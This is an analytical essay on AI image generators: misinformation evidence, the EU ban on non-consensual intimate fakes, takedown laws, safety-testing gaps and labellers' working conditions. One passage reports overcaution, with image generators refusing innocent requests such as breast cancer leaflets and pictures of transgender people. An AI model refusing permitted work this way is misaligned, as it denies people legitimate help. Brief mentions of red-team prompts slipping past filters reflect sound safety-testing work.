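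Labelling some content can also change how people judge unlabelled content. In a 2020 study, Gordon Pennycook and colleagues put warnings on some false headlines and found that people then considered the unmarked false headlines more accurate. Someone whose generated image escapes labelling might benefit in the same way. By contrast, John Ternovski, Joshua Kalla and Peter Aronow found in 2022 that general warnings about deepfakes made people more likely to disbelieve real political videos, without making them better at spotting fakes.

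Neither experiment used generated still pictures, so the size of either effect in a feed full of them is unknown. But the results suggest that a platform should measure how much people believe unlabelled pictures, both real and fake, before deciding that its labels work.

### Was the threat overstated?

Simon, Altay and Mercier argued in 2023 that fears about generative AI and misinformation were "overblown". They thought demand limits misinformation more than supply does, since the internet was already full of free falsehoods that few people read, and those who did tended to seek them out. They expected better pictures to add little, because people making misinformation could already use Photoshop and often didn't. They also doubted that personalised falsehoods would persuade many people.

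Their argument depends heavily on how rarely most people see misinformation. Suppose someone reads 50 reliable stories for every false one. If generators doubled the number of false stories she read, she would read one more, and a 2% increase in her reliable reading would offset it with one more true story. But this calculation treats every story as equally important, and one false story can matter far more than 50 minor true ones.

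After a series of major elections, Simon and Altay (2025) concluded in *Don't Panic (Yet)* that the predicted effects had not appeared. They point to field experiments in which even large advertising campaigns barely changed how people voted. The Alan Turing Institute also found no significant evidence that AI had changed election results, according to Tech Policy Press' *The AI Election Panic*. People did make political fakes, including a picture of Taylor Swift endorsing Trump, which Trump shared. Swift could correct it in front of an enormous audience, which most people depicted in fakes can't do.

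Babwah Brennen, Sanderson and de la Puerta (2025), in *When it comes to understanding AI's impact on elections*, object to both alarm about that impact and dismissal of it. They tried to build an archive of AI use in political communications but found only 71 examples. Platforms had restricted researchers' access to data, and political consultants submitted very little. They also had to search Meta's and Google's advertising archives by hand because downloaded records didn't include the AI labels. Given these limits, the small number of examples can't show that political fakes were rare.

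Linzer and Harper (2025), in *Countdown to the Midterms*, warn against mistaking the limited damage of 2024 for stability. Cunliffe-Jones and colleagues add that some harms don't require a large audience. One believer in the "Pizzagate" conspiracy theory brought a gun to a Washington restaurant, and measuring the average effect on voters would not reveal such a danger.

Simon, Altay and Mercier make the stronger case about the 2024 elections, because the predicted effects would have been large enough to notice. The evidence doesn't support extending their conclusion to every kind of harm or every country. They acknowledge that they relied mainly on evidence from wealthy democracies, and they don't dispute that generated sexual images and scams hurt individuals. They also argue that exaggerated fears about disinformation can reduce trust in accurate news, which would harm the institutions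 that warnings about disinformation are meant to protect.

Fact-checkers are finding more AI content, and many people misjudge pictures in tests, but existing data can't show how many fakes escape notice, or how much of any fall in public trust is due to generated pictures rather than to politicians or the press. Babwah Brennen and colleagues suggest adding a field to advertising archives to record whether each political advertisement uses AI. This would make paid fakes much easier to count, but it would miss ordinary posts like the ones that spread the Pentagon picture.

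## What the law asks of each party

The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to keep those advertising archives. Legal texts show which parties legislators placed duties on and which they allowed to complain, but not who gets hurt. A right is worth little if its holder can't enforce it, so the remedies matter as much as the duties.

### Roles in the EU's AI Act

The AI Act sorts parties by what they do with a system. A provider develops a system, or has one developed, and offers it under its own name. A deployer uses a system for anything other than purely personal purposes. The Act mentions "affected persons" but does not define them. It covers providers outside the EU if they offer their systems there, according to the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

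These roles don't line up well with the ones researchers use:

| Party | Role in research on harm | Probable role in the AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, running its own model in ChatGPT | Developer and deployer | Provider |
| Adobe, offering OpenAI's model in Firefly | Deployer | Provider of Firefly |
| A café owner who generates a poster | User | Deployer |
| A teenager using an app at home | User | None |
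| A woman in a fake nude | Person depicted | Affected person |

Adobe's position matters most here because providers have heavier duties than deployers and can't simply leave those duties to the developer of the underlying model.

Affected persons get much less from the Act. Anyone can complain to the authorities about a breach. Affected persons also have a right to an explanation, but only of decisions based on certain high-risk systems, such as those that assess loan or job applications. This right doesn't help a woman depicted in a fake nude, because the image isn't a decision.

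The photographer in Porto benefits somewhat from the rules on general-purpose models, which cover the large image models. Developers of these models must have a policy for respecting copyright opt-outs and publish a summary of their training data. The summary lists the main datasets and the websites that supplied the most material, so a small portrait site is unlikely to appear in it.

### The ban on intimate images made without consent

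Since 2 December 2026 the Act has banned AI systems that make sexual or intimate pictures of real people without their consent. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which was mainly meant to simplify the Act, introduced the ban. The European Commission hadn't proposed a ban. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, national governments and the European Parliament each added one in March 2026, two months after the Grok episode.

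The ban applies to realistic pictures, video and audio that show an identifiable person's intimate parts or the person engaged in sexually explicit activity. Consent must be "freely-given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit", and must cover that particular use of the system. Posting a holiday photograph therefore doesn't count as consent, nor does having approved an earlier generated nude. A parallel ban on child sexual abuse material applies regardless of consent, with narrow exceptions for purposes such as police work and safety testing.

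The regulation's ban excludes cartoons, pictures of invented people, and partly nude pictures in which the intimate parts stay covered. Many of the bikini pictures Grok produced would probably fall outside it, as would brightening or cropping a stolen real nude photograph. If a user puts a celebrity's face on a sex worker's body, the ban protects the celebrity but probably doesn't protect the sex worker unless viewers can recognise her too.

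A provider can break the ban in two ways. One is to offer a system intended for such pictures. The other is to offer a general system that foreseeably and repeatedly produces them, without significant technical modification, and that lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. The European Union's examples of safeguards include:

- removing explicit pictures from the training data
- training the model to refuse
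- filtering prompts and finished pictures
- detecting abusive accounts
- letting people report misuse.

Safeguards must match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the pictures or make them sufficiently unlikely. They don't have to be perfect, but the provider must respond when people get round them. A system intended for intimate pictures must be distributed so that the provider can collect and prove the consent of the person depicted.

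Deployers break the ban only if they set out to make such a picture. Someone who types a harmless prompt and gets an explicit result has not broken it. The Act leaves purely personal activity out of its definition of a deployer, so the ban may not cover a boy who makes a fake nude of a classmate at home. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*, writes that the ban covers anyone who uses an app for this purpose, but the exclusion makes that doubtful. National criminal law would have to deal with a case like the boy's. A 2024 EU directive requires member states to criminalise making and publicly sharing sexually explicit fakes, but gives them until June 2027.

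### Fines and enforcers

The maximum fine for a company is €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The percentage takes over at a turnover of

€35 million ÷ 0.07 = €500 million

For small and medium-sized firms, however, the Act sets the limit at whichever figure is lower. A "nudifier" business, which sells software for undressing people in photographs, would face a maximum fine of €140,000 if it turned over €2 million a year. Large companies, most of which already have filters, therefore face the heaviest fines. Authorities can also order a system off the market, which would probably worry a small operator more than a fine.

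*Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will* (Köver, 2026) describes enforcement as a job for national authorities, such as Germany's Bundesnetzagentur, which has received more than 40 new posts for its work on AI. That is true for most nudifiers, but the regulation gives the Commission's AI Office sole charge of a provider when the same company developed both the system and its underlying general-purpose model, or when the system is part of a very large platform or search engine. Grok on X would meet both conditions. A nudifier that an anonymous operator has built on somebody else's open model meets neither, so national authorities have to deal with the businesses that are hardest to find.

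*EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (Kitson, 2026) reports that Michael McNamara, one of the MEPs who led the work on the ban, said victims had previously been left to seek a remedy themselves and that the EU was now stopping the abuse "at source". Victims still have to take some steps themselves. The European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply* tells individuals that they can complain to the authorities or enforce the ban directly in court. The regulation leaves personal remedies, such as claims over privacy or one's image, to national law, so victims of the same website could get different outcomes in Lisbon and Berlin.

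### The first day of the ban

On the morning the EU's ban on AI nudifiers began, the news site Indicator found that nine of the ten most-visited nudifier websites were still reachable in Germany and Italy (Mantzarlis, 2026, *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today*). The ten sites had received 6.3 million visits from the EU in October, about a sixth of their worldwide total of more than 38 million.

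The testers didn't want to use a real person's photograph without consent, so they uploaded a realistic generated picture to ten sites. No site rejected the picture for its content. Eight began processing it without payment, and six produced a nude result for free. The sites' main precaution seemed to be asking users to confirm that they had consent, through a tick box or a pop-up warning.

This doesn't prove that any one site broke the law, because the ban protects only real people and the person in the test picture didn't exist. An operator could claim that its software would have recognised and refused a real woman's photograph. That is implausible, but outsiders can't check it without doing what the law forbids. Mantzarlis concludes that regulators need to see fully how the sites process uploads, or to have a legally protected way to test them with real photographs that people have donated.

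The AI Office can demand explanations of the systems it supervises and inspect a company's premises in the EU, and national authorities have similar powers. These powers are of little use against an operator with no known address. One morning is too little time to judge any law, and the October visits came before the ban. Repeating the test in mid-2027 would be much more informative.

On the same day, the Commission turned to companies it could find. It asked Google, Apple and Meta how nudifiers reach people through Google Play, Google Search, the App Store and Meta's services, and what the companies had done about it. The European Commission says app stores are often the main route to these apps.

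### Marking generated pictures

The Act requires the provider to add a mark that software can read, such as a watermark or metadata, to generated pictures. Separately, the deployer must tell viewers when a picture is a deepfake, which the Act defines as content that resembles real people, places or events and would wrongly appear authentic. Both duties start on 2 August 2026, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Commission opens consultation on draft guidelines for AI transparency obligations*.

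Providers whose systems were already on the market had until 2 December to add machine-readable marks. Some reports, such as Stanciuc's, confuse this duty with the labelling duty and give December as the deadline for labelling all generated content. *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) correctly limits the deadline to the older systems' machine-readable marks. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of turnover. The Commission has published free, optional icons for visible labels. Artistic and satirical works need only a discreet notice.

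Each duty helps different stakeholders. Machine-readable marks help fact-checkers, platforms, and developers who want to keep generated pictures out of their training data, but not a passer-by looking at a printed poster, who depends on the café owner's duty to disclose. That duty probably doesn't apply if the baker and shop on the poster don't resemble any real person or shop. Private individuals have no duty to disclose, so someone who posts a fake picture of an explosion for fun can leave it unlabelled. Experiments on whether labels change what viewers believe have had mixed results.

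### Getting a picture taken down

A ban on tools doesn't remove pictures that already exist. In *Targeted and Ignored*, Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) searched for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament on 200 websites known for sexual fakes and similar material. They found 50 members "depicted in or associated with" such fakes. Of these, 46 were women, or about one in six of the women in the Parliament. Manipulated sexual pictures of eight of the members, all women, were online at the time. Another 22 members appeared on pages that showed their portrait or biography beside a link to a nudifier. Many of the remaining hits were search results for pages that no longer existed.

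The women depicted have strong legal rights, but these are hard to enforce. Shultz and colleagues argue that a sexual fake of an identifiable person is plainly unlawful under the GDPR. However, the victim usually has to find the picture and complain, the operator is often anonymous or outside the EU, and search engines remove results one web address and one person at a time. The Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to assess risks such as gender-based violence, but the small sites that hold most of the material only have to respond to notices. EU law sets no fixed deadline for removal, but Shultz and colleagues report that the United States and Britain now require it within 48 hours.

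In the United States, the Take It Down Act of 2025 puts duties on users and platforms. Publishing a realistic fake intimate image of an adult without consent can bring up to two years in prison, and publishing one of a minor can bring up to three. Since May 2026, platforms that carry users' content have had to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request and make reasonable efforts to find identical copies. The person depicted can demand removal, but the Act gives her no right to sue a platform that doesn't comply. The Federal Trade Commission, a consumer protection agency, enforces the removal rules instead. The Act does not require developers or deployers to stop their generators from making these images.

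Under English law, it has been a crime since January 2024 for a user to share an intimate fake of an adult without consent. Since February 2026, it has also been a crime to make one without consent, or to ask somebody else to make one, even if the maker never shows it to anyone. The Online Safety Act requires platforms to deal with illegal pictures. Ofcom enforces the Act but doesn't rule on individual complaints, so a woman who can't get a platform to remove a picture may have to bring her own claim for misuse of private information. In December 2025, British ministers also announced that they would ban nudification tools, which would extend the duties to developers and deployers.

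South Korea goes further. Since late 2024, making a sexual fake can bring up to seven years in prison, and knowingly possessing or watching one can bring up to three. None of the EU, American or British rules described here makes it a crime to possess or watch fakes of adults. A state-funded centre asks websites to delete pictures on victims' behalf, so victims don't have to search for every copy themselves. A separate AI law, in force since January 2026, requires businesses that offer generators, but not ordinary users, to label the results.

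Chinese law spreads duties most widely. Under labelling rules from September 2025, companies that offer generators must add visible labels and hidden metadata, platforms must check uploads for them, and users must declare generated content when they post it. An earlier rule requires face-editing services to prompt users to notify the person shown and get that person's separate consent. China's Civil Code also bars people from using technology to forge someone's likeness, whether or not the picture is sexual, and the person depicted can sue, which is a broader right than the EU ban gives. Because the metadata identifies the company that generated the picture and services must know their users' real identities, the system helps victims trace fakes but could also help the government trace satirists.

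### Duties and remedies in the EU

The table below combines the AI Act with the EU's rules on data protection, copyright and platforms.

| Stakeholder | Main duties | Main rights | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer, or deployer offering a generator under its own name | Safeguards against banned pictures; machine-readable marks | To respond before a fine | Appeal to a court |
| User at work | Not to make banned pictures; to disclose deepfakes | To respond before a fine | Appeal to a court |
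| User at home | Probably none under the AI Act; national criminal law applies | Data protection for account details and uploads | Complaint or court claim |
| Platform | To act on notices; if very large, to assess risks | To respond before a fine | Appeal to a court |
| Data source | None | To opt out of commercial training | Copyright claim |
| Data subject | None | To object or ask for erasure, if identifiable | Data protection complaint or court claim |
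| Person depicted | None | To refuse consent to intimate pictures; to ask for erasure | Notice to the platform, complaint, or court claim |
| Affected party misled by a picture | None | Disclosure, if a deployer made a deepfake | Complaint |
| Group shown by stereotype | None | None that clearly applies | Usually none |
| Regulator | To supervise and enforce | To demand information, inspect and fine | Can act without a complaint |

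Data sources, data subjects and people depicted can use their remedies only if they know that the picture exists, and nobody has to notify the person depicted. A company facing a fine, by contrast, receives the regulator's findings and a chance to answer them.

### People without a remedy

Suppose a generator shows nearly every engineer as a man. A girl who sees the pictures and gives up on engineering has no contract with the developer, no picture of herself to have deleted, and no way to prove what changed her mind. The EU directive on sex discrimination in access to goods and services excludes the content of media and advertising. The amended AI Act allows companies to process sensitive personal data to look for bias in an image generator, subject to strict conditions, but the European Union added a sentence clarifying that they don't have to look for it.

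A group can sometimes go to court without an individual victim. In 2008 the EU's Court of Justice ruled against a Belgian employer that had publicly said it wouldn't hire immigrants. An equality body brought the case, and no rejected applicant had come forward. A lawyer would find it much harder to apply the same law to a thousand skewed pictures made for a thousand different customers, because the pictures don't involve an announced policy of refusing people jobs.

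Allocative harm is probably easier to challenge in law than representational harm, even though researchers have measured it less. If an image service works badly for customers who write in a dialect associated with an ethnic minority, they could argue that they are getting a worse service because of their ethnicity. They would need something like the aubergine and brinjal test to prove it.

An illustrator who loses commissions to cheaper generated pictures has no legal claim for that loss alone, since competition is legal. Her only likely claim is under copyright law.

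### Free expression and vague wording

The EU ban restricts what people can make, so it needs a justification under European human rights law. A realistic nude of a politician might be satire, and the ban has no exception for satire. The EU replies that the ban is closely tailored, because it covers only realistic pictures of identifiable people who haven't consented. A cartoonist can still draw the politician naked. This reply seems fair for most satire, which rarely depends on viewers mistaking the picture for a photograph.

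Companies may restrict more speech than the regulation does. A provider risks a large fine if it blocks too little and no penalty under this ban if it blocks too much, so the safest response is to refuse borderline requests. This could block images for breast cancer leaflets, life drawing and harmless pictures of transgender people. Ungless and colleagues saw DALL-E 2 refuse some innocent requests for pictures of transgender people in 2023, long before any such fine existed. The regulation expressly permits medical uses and artistic nudes of invented people, but it doesn't require companies to generate them.

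The wording is also vague. A developer can't easily tell in advance which safeguards a regulator will accept as "reasonable and adequate", or how much work counts as a "significant technical modification". Fine-tuning a model on twenty pictures takes little effort but can greatly change its output. The Commission has published draft guidelines, but it is taking comments on them until 8 January 2027, so companies had to comply before they could read the final version. Defenders of flexible wording can answer that a fixed list of filters would soon be out of date, and that nudifier operators could use it to work out the least they had to do.

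Developers of open models have the most reason to worry about this because they can't recall a release. In *Addition to the AI Act*, Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann (2026) support the ban on behalf of the campaign group AlgorithmWatch but want protection for legitimate uses. They also ask legislators to cover only systems without adequate safeguards and to avoid endangering open-source development. The final text partly addresses these requests by taking into account how a model is released. According to Köver, someone who removes the safeguards from an open model becomes responsible for the result as a new system. This is fair to the original developer, but it shifts responsibility to the person regulators are least likely to find.

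In *AI Omnibus deal*, EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, objects more to the legislative package than to the ban. It calls the harms "real and severe" but complains that legislators put the ban into a law that was presented as technical simplification and also delayed other safeguards. The regulation did postpone the rules for high-risk systems, to December 2027 and August 2028. Those rules would do little for a woman depicted in a fake nude, but they matter to people whom AI systems assess for jobs and loans.

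Critics of the American law worry more about the takedown process. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, warned that 48 hours gives small platforms too little time to check a request, so they will delete lawful pictures to be safe. The Act protects platforms that remove a picture in good faith, and it has no specific penalty for a false request. A politician could try to use it to remove an embarrassing but genuine photograph. Supporters can point out that a request needs a signature and a statement made in good faith, and that a fake nude can spread through a school in an afternoon. The law could keep its deadline and still better protect people whose pictures are wrongly removed, for example with a quick appeal.

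## Why some stakeholders' harms get more attention

Researchers, companies, journalists and legislators attend to different people, so an explanation that works for one audience may fail for another. Researchers have tested image generators for stereotypes like those in pictures of engineers more than for any other harm, yet a girl who gives up on engineering after seeing such pictures has almost no legal remedy. A new European ban protects women depicted in fake nudes, but few safety tests cover that harm.

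### What safety tests cover

*Gaps in the Safety Evaluation of Generative AI* (Rauh, Marchal and colleagues, 2024) covers more than 200 safety evaluations of generative systems published between January 2018 and mid-December 2023. The great majority tested only text, and few tested images. Malicious use, harm to people's autonomy, and effects on jobs and the environment received little coverage in any medium. Most evaluations examined only a model's output, not the people who use it or the society around it.

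Even the well-covered topics were tested narrowly. Weidinger and colleagues had counted 83 tests of representational harm by October 2023. Of these, 60 covered only text and 14 were about links between binary gender and occupation. Two months later, Rauh and colleagues, from the same Google DeepMind group, counted 95 tests on representation and toxicity, 21 of them about gender and occupation. If the two teams sorted the tests in the same way, seven of the 12 extra tests were about gender and occupation, already the most familiar topic.

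Evaluations repeatedly cover the same harms partly because developers reuse existing tests. Two tests from 2018, Winogender and WinoBias, check whether software can tell whom a pronoun refers to. Given "The engineer rang the client because she was late", software that assumes engineers are men will link "she" to the client. Developers later used these tests as general measures of bias in language models, and Rauh and colleagues report that the same framework inspired an image check in OpenAI's system card for DALL-E 2. This framework can't detect prejudice about disability, religion or class.

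Research on bias in image generators has focused mostly on gender. *Survey of Bias In Text-to-Image Generation* (Wan, Subramonian et al., 2024) covers 36 papers on bias, 32 of which address gender. Of those 32, 23 looked at occupations. Only six papers covered cultural or geographical bias, and only six looked beyond men and women.

The range of attributes tested has widened a little since. *Operationalizing Fairness in Text-to-Image Models* (Smith, Thirugnana Sambandham et al., 2026) reviewed work from 2022 to 2025 and found that some tests included disability and personality traits, but automated audits still focused on gender and on race or skin tone. Disability now has its own benchmark in *Beyond wheelchairs and blindfolds* (2026).

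Even heavily studied harms lack an agreed standard. Smith and colleagues distinguish "target fairness", where researchers name an ideal and measure the distance from it, from "threshold fairness", where they also say how much distance is acceptable. Most papers set only a target, and few justify their choice. Suppose a regulator allowed generators to differ from labour statistics by up to 5 percentage points. If women were 16% of engineers in those statistics, a generator that showed women in 10% of its pictures of engineers would fail, because the minimum would be 11%. Without such a threshold, a company can present any reduction in the gap as success.

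Tests of forbidden content are also less developed for pictures than for text. *AILuminate* (2025), a safety benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, includes only a pilot set of 774 prompts for image generators. Commercial systems gave unsafe results less than 1% of the time, while open systems did so up to 14% of the time. *Who is Responsible?* (2025), a survey of benchmarks for generative AI, found that they cover toxicity and bias heavily but deepfakes very little. Sexual deepfakes are much more prominent in incident records than in these tests.

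### What OpenAI reports about its own models

Developers often release a new model with a system card, a document that describes the model's tests and safeguards. OpenAI has done this for its image generators since 2022, so its priorities are easier to follow than those of most companies.

Before releasing DALL-E 2, OpenAI invited 23 outside researchers to look for flaws, according to a press report in the AI Incident Database. The model's system card discussed stereotypes and harassment, and it acknowledged that designers, photographers and artists might lose work. In July 2022, OpenAI began making the people in DALL-E 2's images more diverse. *Reducing bias and improving safety in DALL·E 2* reported that users became 12 times more likely to say the images included people of diverse backgrounds. It didn't give the starting rate, so the share could have risen from 1% to 12% or from 8% to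 96%.

OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) reports that outside experts also tested the next model and that OpenAI made it refuse requests for pictures in the style of a living artist. OpenAI (2025) then focused on the "marginal risks" of GPT-4o's built-in image generator, meaning risks that earlier generators did not pose. The GPT-4o card still discussed demographic bias and artists' styles.

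OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, from September 2026, reports results for nine categories of forbidden pictures, such as sexual content, hate and violence, but contains no test for stereotypes and nothing about artists. OpenAI wrote prompts designed to produce forbidden pictures, and about 1.1% of them got one past the filters, compared with 1.6% for the previous model, a difference that could be due to chance. OpenAI also tested whether the model could answer questions about biology and hacking by writing the answers inside a picture.

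The card does list more convincing deepfakes of real people as the main new danger, but its results don't show how well the filters protect the people depicted. A nude of a colleague and a nude of an invented woman would presumably both count as "sexual", while other compromising pictures of real people fall under "other", together with religious satire and attempts to trick the filters. For data subjects, the card includes one sentence about removing personal information from the training data. It doesn't mention any outside group that helped to define or test for harm.

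Other developers have also reported less about bias. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) scored 186 developers' reports on AI models of many kinds from 0 (nothing on the topic) to 3 (detailed results). The average score for bias fell from 1.5 for models released in the third quarter of 2022 to 0.32 for those released in the second quarter of 2025. It rose to 1.09 in the following quarter, the last in the data, so the decline may not be permanent. One person at a for-profit developer told the researchers that, in the current political climate, bias is "something we downplay".

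### Power, legitimacy and urgency

Management researchers have a theory about which stakeholders get a company's attention. Ronald Mitchell, Bradley Agle and Donna Wood proposed it in 1997 and called the priority that managers give to a stakeholder's claims "salience". They argued that salience rises with the number of attributes managers believe the stakeholder has, out of three:

- *Power* is the ability to impose one's will on the company. It can be coercive (force or a lawsuit), utilitarian (giving or withholding money and other resources) or normative (influence through symbols and reputation).
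- *Legitimacy* means that people generally regard the stakeholder's claim as proper.
- *Urgency* means that the stakeholder can't accept delay and considers the claim critical.

Someone with none of the attributes is not a stakeholder in this theory, which leaves 2³ − 1 = 7 possible combinations. *Taking stock of the stakeholder salience tradition* (Khurram, Pestre and Charreire Petit, 2019) reviews 57 articles on the theory. It lists 13 that tested the theory at a single point in time, and most of these found that the attributes are associated with salience. One of them, a 2007 survey by James Mattingly, found that firms cooperate with stakeholders who have power and legitimacy, but mainly communicate with those who have urgency.

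The table below applies Mitchell, Agle and Wood's theory to image generators, which they were not writing about. Its entries are judgements rather than measurements.

| Group | Power | Legitimacy | Urgency | Class in the theory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film studios and picture agencies | High: lawsuits and licences | High | High | Definitive (all three) |
| Individual artists | Low alone, higher in a joint lawsuit | High | High | Dependent (no power) |
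| People depicted in sexual images | Low | High | Very high: pictures spread in hours | Dependent (no power) |
| Stereotyped groups | Low | High, though politically disputed | Low: the harm builds slowly | Discretionary (legitimacy only) |
| Data subjects | Low | High | Low: most don't know | Discretionary (legitimacy only) |

This explanation fits companies' behaviour fairly well. In June 2026, Getty announced an agreement that lets OpenAI display Getty's pictures, which is cooperation in Mattingly's sense. The baker in Porto can at most read a privacy policy. The explanation also fits the fact that OpenAI's latest system cards no longer include stereotype tests.

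The theory also suggests that a group without power can get results through others that have it. Khurram and colleagues cite a Dutch case in which campaigners who wanted IHC Caland to change its operations in Burma persuaded financial institutions to take up the demand. These institutions had power over the company but had not been pressing it. Governments played a similar role for the women whose images were edited with Grok to undress them, since xAI announced a ban on such edits only after regulators had begun to act.

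But the theory fits academics badly. It predicts that stereotyped groups will get little attention, yet researchers have studied them more than any other group. Mitchell, Agle and Wood could reply that they were describing managers, who have to worry about lawsuits and sales in a way that university researchers don't.

A more serious difficulty is that anyone filling in the table already knows who got attention and can adjust the entries to match. Power and urgency are matters of degree, and the theory concerns managers' perceptions, which outsiders rarely see. Some critics would stop using urgency to identify stakeholders. Others argue that managers respond to particular claims rather than to groups. For example, an artist might get a quick answer about a copied picture but none about lost commissions.

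### Rival explanations

*Ease of measurement* explains much of why academics study some harms more than others. An auditor can use free software to count the apparent men and women in generated images, then compare the counts with published labour statistics. Non-binary people are harder to count because the software usually has no category for them, and few papers include them.

Difficulty of measurement doesn't explain every gap in attention. Comparing a generator's images for "aubergine" and "brinjal" is no harder than counting who appears in its images of engineers, but hardly anyone has tested dialect this way. Difficulty also can't explain the drop in environmental reporting. Reuel and colleagues found that developers reported energy use and emissions fairly often until 2023 and then much less, although they had already shown that they could measure them. An interviewee said that companies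 "don't want to make themselves look bad".

*The make-up of research teams* might explain the neglect of dialect. Teams may overlook harms that none of their members has encountered. The students in Ghana and India who searched for harmful pictures reported broken taboos and misplaced customs that an earlier contest, with mostly North American participants, had no category for. This explanation is more plausible than the simpler one that researchers study harms to people like themselves, because most computing researchers are men, yet harm to women is the most studied topic. Testing it would require comparing researchers' backgrounds with their choice of topics, which none of the reviews of bias tests described here did.

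*News value* best explains why some responses were fast. Researchers had reported since 2022 that image generators showed too few women and people with dark skin, and OpenAI had responded with a quiet adjustment. Google stopped Gemini from generating people once its mistakes had spread online in 2024. Occupation audits would have missed those mistakes, so neither ease of measurement nor the number of studies can explain Google's reaction. Power might explain it, because some of the people complaining about Gemini had large audiences and political allies.

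Comparing the photographer and the baker is the easiest way to test whether the *existence of a legal claim* affects how much attention a harm gets, because both have a stake in the same training picture. The harm to the baker is no harder to study, yet the surveys, opt-out tools, lawsuits and licensing deals are nearly all about artists and copyright owners. Copyright is an obvious difference between the two, though not the only one. Unlike people who happen to be in photographs, photographers also have professional associations that can run a survey or speak to a minister.

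Much of the attention to sexual fakes came before the strongest legal protection. European legislators added their ban two months after Grok's pictures made headlines. A legal claim can therefore result from attention as well as cause it.

These explanations also overlap with salience theory. Khurram and colleagues count litigation as a form of coercive power and say press coverage can suddenly give a stakeholder urgency. If a lawsuit counts as power and a headline counts as urgency, almost any result will support the theory. It is more useful to consider the causes separately. Ease of measurement seems to matter most to academics, while the threat of a lawsuit or a new law seems to matter most to companies. One developer told Reuel and colleagues in an interview that evaluations tend to happen if they help sell the product or "if regulation forces us".

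### The people who label and moderate pictures

Before a company can train a filter to recognise violent or sexual pictures, people usually have to view and label many of them. Once the system is in use, other people review what the filter flags.

The best-known evidence on data labellers' working conditions is Billy Perrigo's January 2023 report in *Time* on Sama, a contractor that labelled material for OpenAI in Kenya. Workers who read descriptions of abuse and violence took home about $1.32 to $2 an hour. In a separate pilot in early 2022, Sama collected 1,400 sexual and violent pictures for OpenAI, some showing child sexual abuse. OpenAI paid the firm $787.50, or about 56 cents a picture. OpenAI said it had never asked for the illegal pictures and blamed a miscommunication. Sama ended all its work for OpenAI months early.

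More recent evidence concerns moderators and labellers in general. *The Guardian* reported in December 2024 that a psychiatrist had examined 144 former Facebook moderators as part of a lawsuit against Meta and Sama in Kenya, and had classed 81% as having severe post-traumatic stress disorder. Equidem, a labour rights organisation, interviewed 113 moderators and data labellers in Colombia, Ghana, Kenya and the Philippines for a 2025 report and documented more than 60 cases of serious harm to mental health.

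These figures do not show how common such illness is. The 144 moderators were claimants who volunteered for an assessment, and Equidem did not choose its interviewees at random. Facebook's moderators also saw mostly real material that users had posted. Someone who checks generated pictures might see less of it, or at least know that the person on the screen doesn't exist. But the students in Punjab were looking at generated pictures, and about two in five used the counsellor.

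Despite this evidence of serious harm, Reuel and colleagues found that only 15 of 186 developers' reports (8%) covered the working conditions of labellers and moderators. Outside researchers covered what developers left out on most other topics, but they had published hardly anything on this one. In its card for Images 2.5, OpenAI mentions "human trainers" as a source of training data and "human reviewers" as part of its monitoring, but doesn't give their number, employer, pay or access to counselling.

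Salience theory partly explains this. The workers have a legitimate and urgent claim but little power, since a contractor usually employs them and the developer can move the work to another country. The theory would therefore class them as "dependent" stakeholders with moderate salience, like people depicted in sexual fakes. But they have received much less attention than this classification would suggest, at least from developers.

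The rival explanations don't fully account for the gap either. The story had news value, since the *Time* report was covered around the world, but developers didn't start reporting regularly as a result. Some moderators do have legal claims and have taken them to court in Kenya. Their distance from research teams may matter, since few AI researchers have done this work or know anyone who has.

Some harms are hard for outsiders to measure because companies control the evidence. An outsider can't find out how many people reviewed images for a particular model, or what they were paid, unless the developer or its contractor discloses it, although the companies have these figures in their accounts. This control also helps explain how much attention harms to data subjects get, since most leading developers keep their training sets secret. By contrast, anyone with an account can see a generator's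 stereotypes.

Researchers can interview workers without a company's permission, as Equidem did, so companies' control of the evidence can't fully explain why some stakeholders' harms get more attention. But these interviews take longer than an audit, and some workers fear breaking confidentiality agreements.

### Is less attention the same as neglect?

Unequal attention may often be reasonable. Billions of generated pictures reach the public every week, while the number of people who moderate them is probably in the thousands. A harm may also have few studies because it is mild or because little can be done about it. If researchers published a tenth as many papers on moderators as on gender stereotypes, they would be neglecting moderators only if the total harm to moderators were more than a tenth of the total harm from gender stereotypes.

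The objection is correct that a count of papers proves little by itself. Companies can also use it to defend some of their choices. For example, even a small chance that a generator could help someone make a biological weapon might justify testing for that risk, although no one has yet suffered that harm.

Nobody can tell that a harm is rare without looking for it. The lack of studies on dialect bias is not evidence that speakers of Indian English get good pictures. Incident counts don't solve the problem, since they depend on press attention. A better check is an estimate that doesn't depend on whether anyone had already noticed the harm. Such estimates exist for sexual deepfakes. In a ten-country survey, about 2% of adults said that somebody had made or shared a sexual deepfake of them, which is hard to reconcile with how rarely published tests cover deepfakes. No comparable estimate seems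 to exist for harms to moderators.

Comparing people with similar interests also avoids part of the objection. The baker and the photographer appear to differ much more in the help available to them than in how badly the use of the portrait might affect them.

Attention doesn't always lead to improvement. Researchers have studied both gender and racial bias heavily, but *BiasIG* reports that newer image models show less gender bias while racial bias persists. Developers may have found gender bias easier to fix, or may have trained their models with the standard gender tests in mind.

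The value of a new study depends on how much it would add to existing research, as well as on the size of the harm. After dozens of papers on gender and occupations, another audit of generated pictures of engineers is unlikely to surprise anyone. A survey of a random sample of the people who moderate pictures for the main image generators, with questions about their pay and health, would be the first of its kind. It would be useful even if it showed that most moderators are well.
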